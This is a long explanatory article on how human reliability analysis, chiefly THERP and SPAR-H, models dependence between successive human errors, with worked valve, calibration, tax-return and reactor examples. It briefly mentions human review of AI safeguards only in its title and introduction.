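# Dependence levels between successive human actions in human reliability analysis, and their use for human review of AI systems

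## Human error probabilities and why they cannot simply be multiplied

Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how likely people are to fail at tasks that a system's safety depends on. It developed from work on nuclear weapons and nuclear power plants. Analysts usually use its results in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines the probabilities of equipment and human failures into the probability of an accident.

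Safety-critical systems often rely on a second human action to back up the first. A colleague may check a valve that an operator has opened, or one operator may open two valves when either would be enough. Multiplying the two error probabilities gives the chance that both actions fail only if the first failure doesn't change the chance of the second, and with people it usually does. Analysts call this link between the failures dependence. They usually account for it with a method from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which grades pairs of actions into five levels of dependence and gives a formula for each. The same problem arises wherever several people review one item in turn, as when human reviewers back up an automated AI safeguard.

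### Error probabilities, failure events and event trees

In human reliability analysis, an error is an action that falls outside the limits a system can tolerate. The term does not imply blame or include sabotage. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), the draft of the THERP manual, covers only people who intend to do the right thing and sometimes fail.

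Swain and Guttmann define a human error probability as a ratio: how many times people make a certain error, divided by how many chances they had to make it. If technicians have to reopen a certain kind of valve after maintenance on 1,000 occasions and forget on 10 of them, the probability of forgetting is 10/1,000, or .01. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) puts ordinary values for skilled actions between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. These are rough figures. When Swain and Guttmann write ".01 (.002 to .02)", they mean a best estimate of .01 and about a 10% chance that the probability lies outside the range in parentheses.

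A PRA contains human failure events, each of which usually combines several subtasks, and it rarely models individual actions such as turning a switch. For instance, after a pipe break drains coolant from a reactor, the operators must at some point switch the emergency pumps from injecting stored water to recirculating the water that has collected at the bottom of the containment building. "Operators fail to switch to recirculation" could be one human failure event. Its subtasks would include recognising that it is time to switch, finding the right step in the procedure and opening a pair of valves. Dependence can arise between subtasks within one event or between whole events. THERP deals with dependence among subtasks, while some later methods apply the same scheme to whole events.

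Analysts represent a sequence of subtasks with an event tree, a diagram that branches into success and failure at each subtask. For example, a technician might set up test equipment and then use it to calibrate a sensor. Two subtasks with two outcomes each give four paths: both right, only the set-up right, only the calibration right, and both wrong. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities on its branches, and the four products add up to 1. Which paths count as failures depends on the application. If the sensor works only when both subtasks are done correctly, three of the four paths are failures. In a system where either subtask is enough, only the path with two errors counts as a failure.

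Multiplying along a path is perfectly sound so long as every branch after the first carries a conditional probability, meaning the probability of an outcome given what happened on the task before. In symbols, for errors A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

This reduces to P(A) × P(B) only when P(B given A) equals P(B), which is what independence means.

Swain and Guttmann give the example of one person who calibrates two dissimilar gauges in succession. The basic error probability, the chance of failing a task considered alone, is .05 for each gauge. If a very large set of records showed that the second calibration was wrong 20% of the time after an error on the first and 4% of the time after a success, the conditional error probability after a failure would be .20. The joint error probability, the chance that both calibrations are wrong, would be .05 × .20 = .01. Multiplying the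 two basic probabilities would give .0025, a quarter of the correct value. This dependence cannot be seen in the separate error rates for the two gauges, because the second calibration is still wrong about 5% of the time overall (.05 × .20 + .95 × .04 = .048). Detecting it requires sorting the second results by the outcome of the first.

### The two valves

In one of the handbook's examples, an operator must reopen two adjacent valves after maintenance. The system works if either valve is open. The probability of forgetting to reopen a valve of this type is .01.

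An analyst who assumes the two omissions are independent multiplies .01 by .01 and gets .0001, or one double omission in 10,000 occasions. But suppose the valves are so close together, and the operator thinks of them so much as a single job, that anyone who forgets one is certain to forget the other. The conditional probability of the second omission is then 1.0, and the joint probability is .01 × 1.0 = .01, a hundred times the first estimate. The second valve may still protect the plant against a mechanical fault in the first, but it does not protect against an operator forgetting the first.

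Dependence of this kind makes failure more likely when one success out of two would have been enough. If the system had needed both valves open, dependence would have made failure less likely. Independent omissions would then disable it with probability 1 − (.99 × .99) = .0199, while omissions that always occurred together would disable it with probability .01. Ignoring dependence is therefore dangerous mainly for backups, second checks and spare equipment, where designers count on the product of the error probabilities being small.

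Most real pairs of actions fall between the two extremes. For the valves, the joint error probability could be anywhere from .0001 to .01, and an analyst who knows only the basic error probabilities cannot tell where in that range it lies.

### How one failure comes to go with another

Swain and Guttmann recognise two sources of dependence. Dependence is direct when the outcome of one task changes the next task or the person doing it. A mistake may make the next step harder, or make the operator so anxious that further mistakes become more likely. Dependence can also come from a common cause, a condition that both tasks share. Heavy stress raises the chance of error on every task a person does under it, even if the tasks do not affect each other. Poor skill or a fixed expectation of what a display will show can do the same. In such cases, the first error is a sign of bad conditions, which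 make a second error more likely even though the first does not cause it. The mathematics of this differs from that of direct dependence.

Swain and Guttmann do not find the distinction between direct and common-cause dependence very useful. When a pipe carrying caustic material breaks and damages the pipe beside it, the dependence is plainly direct. They argue that one human error seldom affects the next in that way. It works through the person's own reaction to having failed, so in a sense almost all human dependence is common cause. They therefore assess both kinds together. This is convenient for an analyst who needs a single number for a branch of the tree, but the analyst can't tell from that number which remedy is needed. Spacing two tasks apart may stop one from disturbing the other, but it does nothing about a misleading instruction that both tasks follow. Cheng and Mosleh (2025)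 argue in *Human Error Dependency Treatment in Human Reliability Analysis* that the root causes of dependence often lie in shared organisational or design factors, and that researchers have explored these too little.

Dependence between two tasks is positive when failure on the first makes failure on the second more likely, and negative when it makes failure on the second less likely. Most people have experienced negative dependence, by taking extra care after a slip or growing careless after a run of successes. An alarm set off by the first mistake can also make people more careful, and rivalry between colleagues can produce negative dependence too.

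THERP covers only positive dependence. Swain and Guttmann justify this by saying that the atmosphere in a nuclear power plant is usually cooperative and that negative dependence is relatively rare there. They give no figures, and their reason is incomplete. A cooperative atmosphere rules out rivals who benefit from each other's mistakes, but not a lone technician who slows down after an error, and the chapter is mainly about tasks that one person performs. For backups, at least, the omission is conservative, because an analyst who treats negatively dependent failures as independent will overestimate the chance of a double failure.

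### From weapons work to the reactor handbook

THERP predates its final manual by some twenty years. Alan Swain introduced the name at a Human Factors Society meeting in November 1962. He and L. W. Rook had developed the method at Sandia, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission. Swain (1963) set out its five steps in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*. The analyst defines the system failure of interest, lists the human operations that affect it, predicts an error rate for each, works out how the errors would affect the system, and recommends changes, repeating the cycle until the remaining risk is acceptable. Swain noted that Sandia had applied the same general procedure to a nuclear weapon system about ten years earlier. He also acknowledged that predicting error rates was partly an art, because laboratory experiments often provoke far more errors than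 ordinary work does.

According to Boring, Swain and his colleagues collected error data through the 1960s mainly to support the reliability of nuclear weapons assembly. In 1969 Swain discussed using THERP in nuclear power with Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø laboratory. The method's large test was WASH-1400, the US government's 1975 study of reactor accident risks. Swain and Guttmann were the study's human reliability analysts, and in it they called dependence "coupling". Hamza points out in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* that the study already avoided treating human failures as independent, because doing so can produce unrealistically small probabilities.

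The dependence levels changed between that study and the handbook. Swain (1978), in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, listed four: zero, moderate, high and complete. The joint failure probability under moderate dependence was the geometric mean of the probabilities under zero and complete dependence. For the two valves, this is the square root of .0001 × .01, or .001. The handbook's 1980 draft added a low level and replaced the geometric means with new formulas that give somewhat higher failure estimates. Swain and Guttmann preferred the new version because they found it easier to understand and more flexible, and they did not present it as the result of new measurements.

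The final version, Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, followed in 1983, four years after the accident at Three Mile Island drew attention to operators' errors. A companion volume, *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983), sets out the method as a twelve-step procedure. The analyst assesses dependence in the eighth step, after drawing the event trees, assigning an error probability to each task and adjusting it for conditions such as stress.

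THERP's dependence model is still the most widely used. Paglioni and Groth (2022) report in *Dependency definitions for quantitative human reliability analysis* that most HRA methods incorporate it. Yang and Park (2026) found in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the field still relied on the original equations and that the proposed alternatives had remained largely at the research stage. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has published its own model for examining how failure of one action changes the context of later ones.

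### Data, judgement and the place of the model

Swain and Guttmann thought the best way to assess dependence was to measure it. If people have performed two tasks many times under the relevant conditions, the analyst can count how often the second failed after the first failed, and how often it failed after the first succeeded. Where such data exist, they should replace the five-level dependence model. Bell and Swain likewise say that analysts should drop the handbook's error probabilities whenever they find better figures.

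Without data, an analyst can judge the conditional probability directly from the nature of the tasks. Swain and Guttmann often did this, as in a case from WASH-1400 in which a technician checks three setpoints, the values at which safety instruments respond. The technician first sets up test equipment, with a .01 chance of doing so wrongly. If the setup is wrong, all three setpoints will appear to need adjustment. The analysts reasoned that the technician would adjust the first without questioning it. When the second also seemed to be off, nine technicians in ten would grow suspicious, recheck the equipment and find the mistake. The tenth would adjust the second and third as well. The probability of wrongly adjusting all three is therefore .01 × 1.0 × .1 × 1.0 = .001. Treating the adjustments as three independent errors, each with a probability of .01, would have given .000001.

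Swain and Guttmann based the .1 in that calculation on judgement rather than measurement. They argued that the situation was unusual and the dependence model did not cover it adequately, and that analysts should generally use whichever estimate they have most confidence in. They also used direct judgement to refine the case. Because a large apparent miscalibration should arouse suspicion sooner than a small one, they assumed that half the faulty set-ups would produce a large discrepancy and half a small one, and judged that nine in ten technicians would stop at the first setpoint if the discrepancy was large. These figures reduce the chance of three wrong adjustments to about .0005.

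The dependence model is for cases where the analyst has neither usable records nor reasoning as specific as this. Swain and Guttmann describe it as an aid to estimating conditional probabilities. In a typical case, a second person checks the first person's work, and the analyst has figures for how accurately the first person works but none for how well the second catches mistakes. The analyst then uses the first person's error probability for the checker and raises it to allow for dependence.

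Such cases are common because conditional probabilities take many trials to measure. If an operator forgets a valve once in 100 times, 10,000 trials will yield about 100 first omissions, and only those trials provide data on what happens after a first omission.

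## The five dependence levels and their formulas

Swain and Guttmann give a formula for the conditional error probability at each of THERP's five dependence levels: zero, low, moderate, high and complete. Once the analyst has chosen a level, they need only the basic error probability of the second task.

That figure, N, already includes the analyst's adjustment for performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as stress and training that make errors more or less likely. If the first task has failed, the second fails with the following probability.

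| Dependence level | Probability that the second task fails, given that the first failed | Dependence weight w |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 1/20 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 1/7 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 1/2 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

The formulas in the 1980 draft match those that Yang and Park reproduce from the 1983 edition (equations 10-14 to 10-18). Later methods adopted them unchanged. Boring (2015), in *A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events*, gives the example of SPAR-H, a method the NRC published in 2005, which uses the same levels and calculations.

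### One formula with five weights

The five formulas are really one formula with five different weights:

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = w + (1 − w)N.

For low dependence, w is 1/20, and 1/20 + (19/20)N equals (1 + 19N)/20. The weight w is the fraction of the distance from N to 1 by which dependence raises the conditional error probability. That probability is N when w = 0 and halfway between N and 1 when w = 1/2.

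We can also read the formula by dividing the occasions when the first task fails into two kinds. On a fraction w of them, the second task is bound to fail too. On the rest, it fails at its usual rate, N. Under high dependence, for instance, a checker reviewing a colleague's mistake would have no chance of catching it half the time and the usual chance the other half. Swain and Guttmann decided roughly what conditional probabilities they wanted and chose equations that produced them, rather than deriving the formulas from a mechanism like this.

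The next table gives the conditional error probability for three basic values.

| Dependence level | N = .1 | N = .01 | N = .001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | .1 | .01 | .001 |
| Low | .145 | .0595 | .0510 |
| Moderate | .229 | .151 | .144 |
| High | .55 | .505 | .5005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

N falls by a factor of 100 from left to right, but under high dependence the conditional probability only falls from .55 to about .50. When N is small, the result is nearly equal to the weight. Swain and Guttmann therefore suggest that analysts use .05, .15 and .5 for the three intermediate levels whenever the basic error probability is .01 or less.

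In this range, the estimated probability that both actions fail depends far more on the choice of dependence level than on the reliability of the second action. Suppose a plant replaces a checker who misses 1 error in 100 with one who misses 1 in 1,000. If dependence is high, the estimated probability that an error gets past both people falls by less than 1%.

The weights also cap the benefit of a second action, because the joint error probability is always at least w times the probability of the first error. A second action can therefore reduce the estimated risk by a factor of at most 20 under low dependence, 7 under moderate and 2 under high, even if the person performing it almost never makes mistakes when working independently.

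When N is large, however, the level makes little difference, because N is already close to 1. Swain and Guttmann show this with routine inspection tours, in which an operator walks through the plant looking for anything unusual. They estimate that the operator will miss a valve in the wrong position 90% of the time on the first day, and more often on later days as the wrong position comes to look normal. One inspector touring daily has about a 20% chance of finding the valve within 30 days. Three inspectors on separate shifts have a 48% chance if they are independent. Some reviewers with operating experience objected that the later shifts would assume the day shift had already found anything unusual. With moderate dependence for the evening shift and high dependence for the night shift, the chance of finding the valve drops only to 40%. Swain and Guttmann accepted that assuming independence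 was psychologically wrong, but kept the assumption because they considered it accurate enough.

### After a success

A second set of formulas applies when the first task succeeds. They have the same form, with the basic success probability n = 1 − N in place of N. The probability that the second task also succeeds is n, (1 + 19n)/20, (1 + 6n)/7, (1 + n)/2 or 1 for the five levels in order. The probability of an error after a success is therefore (1 − w)N. If N is .01, this is .01 under zero dependence, .0095 under low, .0086 under moderate, .005 under high and 0 under complete dependence.

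The success and failure probabilities at each branching of the event tree must add up to 1, so the probabilities of the remaining branches can be found by subtraction. Boring notes that in practice analysts use the model mostly for failures.

The two sets of formulas are consistent with each other if both tasks have the same basic error probability. Take 10,000 occasions on which an operator must reopen two valves, with N = .01 for each and high dependence between them. The operator forgets the first valve on about 100 occasions, and on 50.5 of those also forgets the second. On the other 9,900 occasions, the operator remembers the first valve, but on 49.5 of them forgets the second. The second valve is therefore forgotten 100 times in all, which matches its basic value of 1%. Dependence concentrates these omissions on the occasions when the operator also forgets the first valve, without making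 them more common overall. If the two basic values differ, the total no longer matches the second task's basic value.

### Three tasks in a row

In a longer sequence, the analyst applies a formula at each step and may choose a different dependence level each time. Swain and Guttmann work through an example with three tasks, whose basic error probabilities are .001, .003 and .005. Dependence is low between the first and second tasks and high between the second and third.

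If the first task has failed, the second fails with probability (1 + 19 × .003)/20 = .05285. If the second has failed too, the third fails with probability (1 + .005)/2 = .5025. The probability that all three fail is then

.001 × .05285 × .5025 = .0000266,

or about 3 in 100,000. Under independence, it would be .001 × .003 × .005 = .000000015, or 1.5 in 100 million, which Swain and Guttmann call unbelievably low for most human activities. The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 1,800. The high-dependence step contributes a factor of about 100 to this and the low-dependence step about 18.

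The probability that all three tasks succeed changes far less. The success formulas give .999 × .99715 × .9975 = .9937, compared with .9910 under independence.

These calculations assume that only the immediately preceding task matters. An operator who fails the first task but gets the second right has the same chance of failing the third as an operator who got both right. In the example this is .0025, half the third task's basic value. Swain and Guttmann admit that the assumption is not entirely valid, but argue that the previous task is generally the main influence and that the basic error probabilities are too uncertain to justify anything more elaborate. They recommend estimating the conditional probabilities directly when an analyst does not believe the assumption in a particular case. The assumption is least plausible when the dependence has a common cause. For example, a misleading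 instruction that affects the first and third tasks can cause errors on both, even if the second task does not use it and goes well.

The order of the tasks can also change the estimate. Suppose two tasks have basic error probabilities of .01 and .001, with high dependence between them. If the less reliable task comes first, the probability of both errors is .01 × .5005, or about .005. If it comes second, the probability is .001 × .505, or about .0005. The first estimate is five times the basic error probability of the more reliable task. Later critics of the mathematics have objected to this kind of result.

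The difference can be larger with three tasks. For basic values of .05, .01 and .001 and high dependence throughout, the chance of failing all three is about .013 in that order and about .0003 in reverse. Swain and Guttmann did not consider this a serious problem, because the basic values in a problem involving dependence are usually equal or differ by less than a factor of three. For complete dependence with an unknown order, they took the joint error probability to be the average of the basic values if each task is equally likely to come first. For .01 and .001, this average is .0055.

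### Where the weights came from

Zero and complete dependence are the ends of the scale by definition, so Swain and Guttmann had to choose only the three points between them. They say that they generally built models by first deciding what they believed about human performance, based on experience and any available data, and then looking for simple mathematical expressions to fit those beliefs, with the help of statisticians. For dependence, they considered several ways of placing the three points. They wanted points that would give believable answers for the usual range of tasks in a nuclear power plant.

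WASH-1400 used a geometric-mean scheme, described in the section on the coupling of human actions in NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Its moderate level was the geometric mean of the joint probabilities for zero and complete dependence, and its high level was the geometric mean of those for moderate and complete dependence.

Another was a logarithmic scale for the conditional error probability. The analyst writes the basic error probability as a power of ten, 10^x, and moves the exponent to zero in four equal steps, which gives conditional probabilities of 10^x, 10^(3x/4), 10^(x/2), 10^(x/4) and 1. If two tasks have the same basic error probability, this scale gives the same results as the geometric means at the moderate and high levels, and adds a low level.

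Swain and Guttmann rejected the logarithmic scale because its joint probabilities were too small when the basic values were small. They thought such figures would often lead analysts to underestimate the influence of human error. Their example used two tasks, each with a basic value of .003, the handbook's general figure for a simple omission or slip. Under low dependence, the logarithmic scale gives a joint error probability of about .00004, while the formula they adopted gives .00016.

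They had also tried dividing the distance between N and 1 into four roughly equal parts, with weights of .25, .5 and .75. This had the opposite fault, because moving from zero to low dependence would increase the joint error probability enormously.

The final scheme is also linear but puts its points closer to the lower end, at about 5%, 15% and 50% of the distance from zero to complete dependence. (The formula for moderate dependence gives 1/7, or 14.3%.) It has no point between high and complete dependence because adding one would have changed the results little. Even moving from high to complete dependence can at most double the conditional error probability.

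The table shows what each scheme gives for the joint error probability of two tasks, each with a basic value of .01.

| Dependence level | Geometric means (WASH-1400) | Logarithmic scale | Even division | Adopted formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | .0001 | .0001 | .0001 | .0001 |
| Low | no such level | .0003 | .0026 | .0006 |
| Moderate | .0010 | .0010 | .0051 | .0015 |
| High | .0032 | .0032 | .0075 | .0051 |
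| Complete | .0100 | .0100 | .0100 | .0100 |

The choice of scheme matters most at the low level, where the largest result is eight times the smallest, compared with about 2.4 times at the high level. The adopted "high" level is the same as the "moderate" level of the even division, since both put the conditional probability halfway between N and 1.

The objection to the even division also applies to the adopted scheme when the basic values are small enough. Going from zero to low dependence multiplies the joint probability by about 6 when N is .01, 51 when N is .001 and 500 when N is .0001. Swain and Guttmann present this growing gap as an advantage. They had little confidence in very low human error probabilities, and multiplying two of them increases the uncertainty. For two tasks with N = .003, independence gives a joint probability of .000009, which they again found unbelievable, and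 they considered the figure for low dependence more realistic. The formulas therefore assume that people seldom achieve extremely low rates of double failure. That may well be right, but Swain and Guttmann believed it before they chose the weights, so the weights cannot count as evidence for it.

The draft calls the weights "interim values" and describes work on dependence as continuing. It also expresses doubt that anyone will ever fully solve the problem of combining realistic estimates with sound statistics. Its introduction to the performance models states that much of the quantification rests on judgement and that others are welcome to verify it. Yang and Park point out that the weights had no documented technical basis and have begun estimating them from simulator data.

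### When dependence raises the risk and when it lowers it

As with the two adjacent valves, dependence raises the probability of failure when one success is enough and lowers it when every task must succeed. The formulas give the size of the effect at the intermediate levels. Suppose an operator has to reopen three valves in turn, with a basic error probability of .01 for each and high dependence between neighbours. If one open valve is enough, the probability of failure is .01 × .505 × .505, or about .0026, compared with .000001 under independence. If all three must be open, the probability is 1 − (.99 × .995 × .995), or about .020, compared with .030 under independence.

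Real systems often mix the two arrangements. Swain and Guttmann give the example of three manual valves that an operator must restore to their normal positions after maintenance. Water can pass through either valve 1 or valve 2 but must then pass through valve 3, so the system needs valve 3 and at least one of the others. Each valve also has a .001 chance of a mechanical fault, independent of everything else. The operator works on the valves in numerical order, with high dependence between each one and the next.

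Swain and Guttmann calculated the system's failure probability twice, once with a basic error probability of .01 for all three valves and once with .05 for valve 3. The table breaks the risk down by human source, but the totals also include about .001 for mechanical faults. The totals come from the formulas without intermediate rounding.

| Basic error probability for valve 3 | Dependence | Operator forgets both valves 1 and 2 | Operator forgets valve 3 but not both of the others | Total probability of system failure |
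|---|---|---|---|---|
| .01 | Zero | .0001 | .0100 | .011 |
| .01 | High | .0051 | .0074 | .0135 |
| .05 | Zero | .0001 | .0500 | .051 |
| .05 | High | .0051 | .0273 | .033 |

In the first case, high dependence makes a double omission on valves 1 and 2 about 50 times as likely, but it also makes the operator less likely to forget only valve 3. The net effect is a small increase, from .011 to .0135, which Swain and Guttmann round to .014. They considered this difference negligible.

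In the second case, their estimate falls from .051 to .038. (They rounded one success probability from .975 to .97, and the unrounded formulas give .033.) They concluded that an analyst who ignored dependence here would be too pessimistic by a factor of about 1.3.

This second result is doubtful, because valve 3 can disable the system on its own. If the operator forgets it 5% of the time, the system must fail at least 5% of the time, however strongly the errors depend on one another. The formulas produce a lower figure only because the basic values are unequal. Nearly all attempts at valve 3 follow a success on valve 2, and after a success the formula for high dependence halves the error probability from .05 to .025. The attempts that follow an omission are too few to offset this, so the overall rate of forgetting valve 3 drops to .03, and the calculation in effect assumes a more reliable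 operator. In the first case, where all the basic values are .01, the overall rate for valve 3 stays at .01 and the comparison is sound.

Swain and Guttmann knew of no convenient way to tell in advance whether dependence would matter much to a particular system. They advised analysts to calculate its effect in each case.

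## How an analyst chooses a level

The analyst's choice of dependence level usually affects the estimate more than the reliability of the second action does. Swain and Guttmann thought the two ends of the scale were relatively easy to recognise, but they wrote, "There are no set rules for differentiating among the three intermediate levels." They left that choice to the analyst's experience, with some general guidelines and examples to help.

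### The handbook's guidelines

The analyst looks first at how the immediately preceding task influences the next one, and at how close the two are in space and time. Dependence is higher between controls that are side by side, or that an operator must use at about the same time, than between controls that are far apart. It is also higher between tasks that are functionally related, so two tasks on one subsystem depend more on each other than on a task in another subsystem. When two people share the work, dependence rises with their similarity in status, training, responsibility and many social and psychological factors.

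An analyst who is unsure which of two levels applies should choose the higher. For a basic error probability of .01, choosing moderate over low multiplies the conditional error probability by about 2.5, and choosing high over moderate multiplies it by about 3.3. Choosing the higher level is cautious only when one success is enough. Swain and Guttmann also advise analysts to reconsider the level whenever the joint error probability is extremely low.

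Functional relatedness is hard to judge because it depends on how the operator sees the equipment. In some plants, operators habitually turn the switches for a pair of motor-operated valves together, one with each hand. Anyone who remembers one switch will remember the other, so dependence is complete for errors of omission (leaving a task out). Errors of commission (doing the task wrongly) need a separate judgement. If both switches turn clockwise, complete dependence is still normally the right choice. If they turn in opposite directions, it probably isn't. A small group of manual valves also counts as one unit for omissions if the written procedure covers them in a single step, unless some should be open and others closed. Swain and Guttmann regretted having no detailed guidelines to offer on this.

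The level of dependence can turn on the details of a task, such as where instruments are placed. Suppose an operator has a .003 chance of misreading each of two similar gauges. Swain and Guttmann would treat the misreadings as independent if the gauges were in different parts of a control panel. They would assume high or complete dependence if the gauges were side by side, their pointers normally lined up, and plant policy was to check both at once. The analyst assesses forgetting to read the gauges separately. Dependence is zero if the two readings are unrelated jobs at different times, but it may be complete if the operator must take them together.

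The handbook's descriptions of the levels give less guidance than these examples. Low dependence is for cases where dependence is clearly above zero but not far above it. It also allows for interactions an analyst may have missed without a detailed task analysis. Under high dependence, performance on the first task very substantially affects performance on the second. Moderate dependence is for cases that fit neither description. These descriptions place the levels on a scale but don't specify which situations belong at each level, so two analysts could agree on every fact about a pair of tasks and still disagree about whether dependence is moderate or high.

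### One tax return, several levels

Swain and Guttmann's most detailed example is a person preparing an income tax return. The table lists the ways of doing the work a second time and the dependence level Swain and Guttmann assign to each. The last column gives the probability that the second attempt also fails, assuming a basic error probability of .01.

| Second piece of work | Type of error | Level | Chance that it also fails |
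|---|---|---|---|
| The same person rechecks at once, adding each column in the same direction | Arithmetic | High | .505 |
| The same person rechecks at once, adding in the opposite direction | Arithmetic | Low | .06 |
| The same person redoes the work 24 hours later without looking at the first version | Arithmetic | Zero | .01 |
| The same person redoes the work 24 hours later without looking at the first version | Misreading an ambiguous instruction | High or complete | .505 or 1 |
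| A tax firm works from the customer's figures | Believable but wrong figures from the customer | Complete | 1 |
| A tax firm and the customer each prepare a return separately | Arithmetic or interpretation | Zero | .01 |

Adding in the opposite direction doesn't eliminate dependence, because some causes of error remain on the page. If the person wrote a 3 that looks like an 8, they may misread it in both directions. Waiting a day removes the arithmetic dependence because the person has forgotten the calculation by then. It doesn't help with an ambiguous instruction, because the same person will read the same words with the same predispositions.

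The right level therefore depends on the type of error as well as on the people and the timing. An analyst who assigns one level to the whole second check will be wrong about some of the errors it should catch. In the last row, Swain and Guttmann treat the firm's errors of interpretation as independent of the customer's. This is open to question, because an instruction that misleads one reader may well mislead another. A professional has probably seen the instruction before, which is a reason to assume less dependence, but not to assume none.

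### The SPAR-H table

In the NRC's SPAR-H method, the analyst chooses a level by asking whether the same crew is responsible for both actions, whether the actions are close in time, whether they take place in the same location, and whether new cues, such as an alarm or a changed reading, appear before the second action. Whaley, Boring and colleagues (2007) reproduce the scheme, which covers sixteen combinations of answers, in *Lessons Learned from Dependency Usage in HERA*.

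| Crew and timing | Same location, no new cues | Same location, new cues | Different location, no new cues | Different location, new cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same crew, close in time | Complete | Complete | High | High |
| Same crew, not close in time | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Different crew, close in time | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Different crew, not close in time | Low | Low | Low | Low |

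Crew and timing largely determine the dependence level. Location matters only when the crew is the same, and new cues matter only when the same crew acts again after a gap. None of the sixteen combinations leads to zero dependence. Even when a different crew acts much later, in another location and with new information, dependence is low, so the conditional error probability is at least .05. An analyst can assign zero dependence only by first deciding that the actions aren't dependent.

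*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) describes a real event that makes a good test. A pressurised-water reactor was already shut down when a relief valve opened and stayed open. The operators isolated the leak within 17 minutes, after the reactor's cooling system had lost about 2,000 gallons of water. The NRC later estimated how likely such an event was to end in core damage. In the most important sequence, the operators fail to diagnose the loss before it stops the shutdown cooling, and then fail to start pumping in water during the 70 minutes they have left.

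Suppose one crew handles both tasks from the control room, and the basic error probability for starting the pumps is .01. Alarms provide new cues between the two tasks when the falling water level disturbs the pumps already running. If the analyst considers the tasks close in time, the table gives complete dependence and a conditional error probability of 1. If not, it gives moderate dependence and a probability of .15. The estimated risk from this sequence is therefore more than six times higher if the analyst counts 70 minutes as close.

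Whaley and Kelly instead set dependence to zero, which would leave the probability at .01, because they expect the alarms to make the operators reassess the situation and recognise the loss of water. This relies on the crew believing the alarms. In Whaley and Kelly's account, the crew might have missed the loss because they disbelieved the instruments showing a falling level, and a crew that disbelieved those instruments may also disbelieve the alarms. Zero dependence is a strong conclusion without evidence of how crews respond to those alarms.

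### Subtasks and whole events

While THERP analysts assign dependence levels between subtasks, SPAR-H analysts assign them between whole human failure events, and this has become common practice. Boring objects that it may violate key assumptions of the original model. He interprets a human failure event as a cluster of subtasks that depend on one another, ending where that dependence ends. Applying the levels between events would then add dependence where there should be none. Boring says this doesn't make current practice wrong or its probabilities invalid, but that the practice doesn't appear to follow the model's original intent.

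The objection is weaker if analysts draw the boundaries between events for other reasons, and Boring explains that they often do. There is no standard way to group human actions into events. In a nuclear PRA, analysts usually work from the top down and define an event as all the human actions that relate to one system or component. An operator who has misunderstood the accident may not understand it any better after moving to the next system.

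Not everyone reads the handbook as Boring does. *Dependencies in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2016), from a project for Swedish plant operators and their regulator, describes the five levels as covering both subtasks and separate actions in an accident sequence. It also reports a practice that doesn't use the levels. When several operations rely on the same diagnosis, the analyst enters the failed diagnosis once in the risk model, as a shared cause of failure for all of them.

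Whaley and Kelly accept that dependence between whole events can occur, but they want analysts to justify it, whereas in THERP analysts have to justify independence between subtasks. *Assessing Dependency in SPAR-H* (Blackman and Boring, 2017) likewise starts from the premise that analysts should not expect to apply dependence often.

### When to override the table

Whaley and Kelly of Idaho National Laboratory wrote their guidance because SPAR-H users kept asking how to apply the table. They tell analysts to decide whether any dependence exists before looking up a level. The analyst needs a compelling reason to think that the first failure affects the second action, and it isn't enough that both failures appear in one accident sequence. Possible reasons include missing or misleading feedback, symptoms that hide one another, and a situation that resembles one the crew has often met.

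These all create or preserve a wrong understanding of the situation. Whaley and Kelly draw on psychological research into how people make sense of events. People fit new information into the explanation they already have. If the information clashes badly enough with that explanation, they may change the explanation or dismiss the information. On this view, dependence between events lasts as long as the mistaken explanation does. A shift change, an interruption or even a restroom break can end it by giving someone a fresh look. A new crew or a long delay may not end the dependence if the whole organisation shares the mistaken belief.

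The analyst therefore has to know why the first action failed. If an operator understood the situation but pressed the wrong button, Whaley and Kelly consider a later failure no more likely than usual. If the operator misunderstood the situation, later actions are likely to be wrong too, until something corrects the misunderstanding.

The analyst should also avoid counting the same influence twice. In SPAR-H, the basic error probability already allows for stress, time pressure and complexity, so Whaley and Kelly would add dependence only for influences it leaves out, such as a wrong diagnosis. Swain and Guttmann, by contrast, deliberately assessed common causes and direct effects together.

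SPAR-H also has a rule for people who check each other's work. The third error in a series of checks must have at least moderate dependence, and the fourth at least high. Some analysts had been applying this rule to any third or fourth event in a sequence. Whaley and Kelly restrict it to a checker who looks over the operator's shoulder as part of a recovery, where the relationship between the two people is a reason to expect dependence. They could not think of a sequence in the NRC's standard risk models in which the second event was a check on the first.

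Whaley and Kelly also let analysts choose a different level from the table's if they can justify it and document their assumptions. But they do not say which level to choose, so the problem of the three middle levels remains. They acknowledge that much of their advice is new and that nobody has evaluated it for use in current PRA modelling.

Their advice works best after a real event, when investigators can find out why the first action failed. An analyst building a general risk model knows only that the first action could fail, and the cause may be a slip on some occasions and a misunderstanding on others. The analyst could treat the dependence weight w as the share of first failures that come from a misunderstanding lasting through the second action. If that share were 1 in 7, moderate dependence would be about right. Simulator exercises or event records could in principle check the estimate.

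### Lessons from event reports

Idaho National Laboratory had met many of these problems earlier, while developing the Human Event Repository and Analysis (HERA) system, which classifies human performance in reports of events at nuclear plants. HERA analysts break each report into a timeline and list every potentially unsafe human action along both axes of a grid. They then mark each pair in which the first error made the second more likely and explain how, but they don't assign a dependence level.

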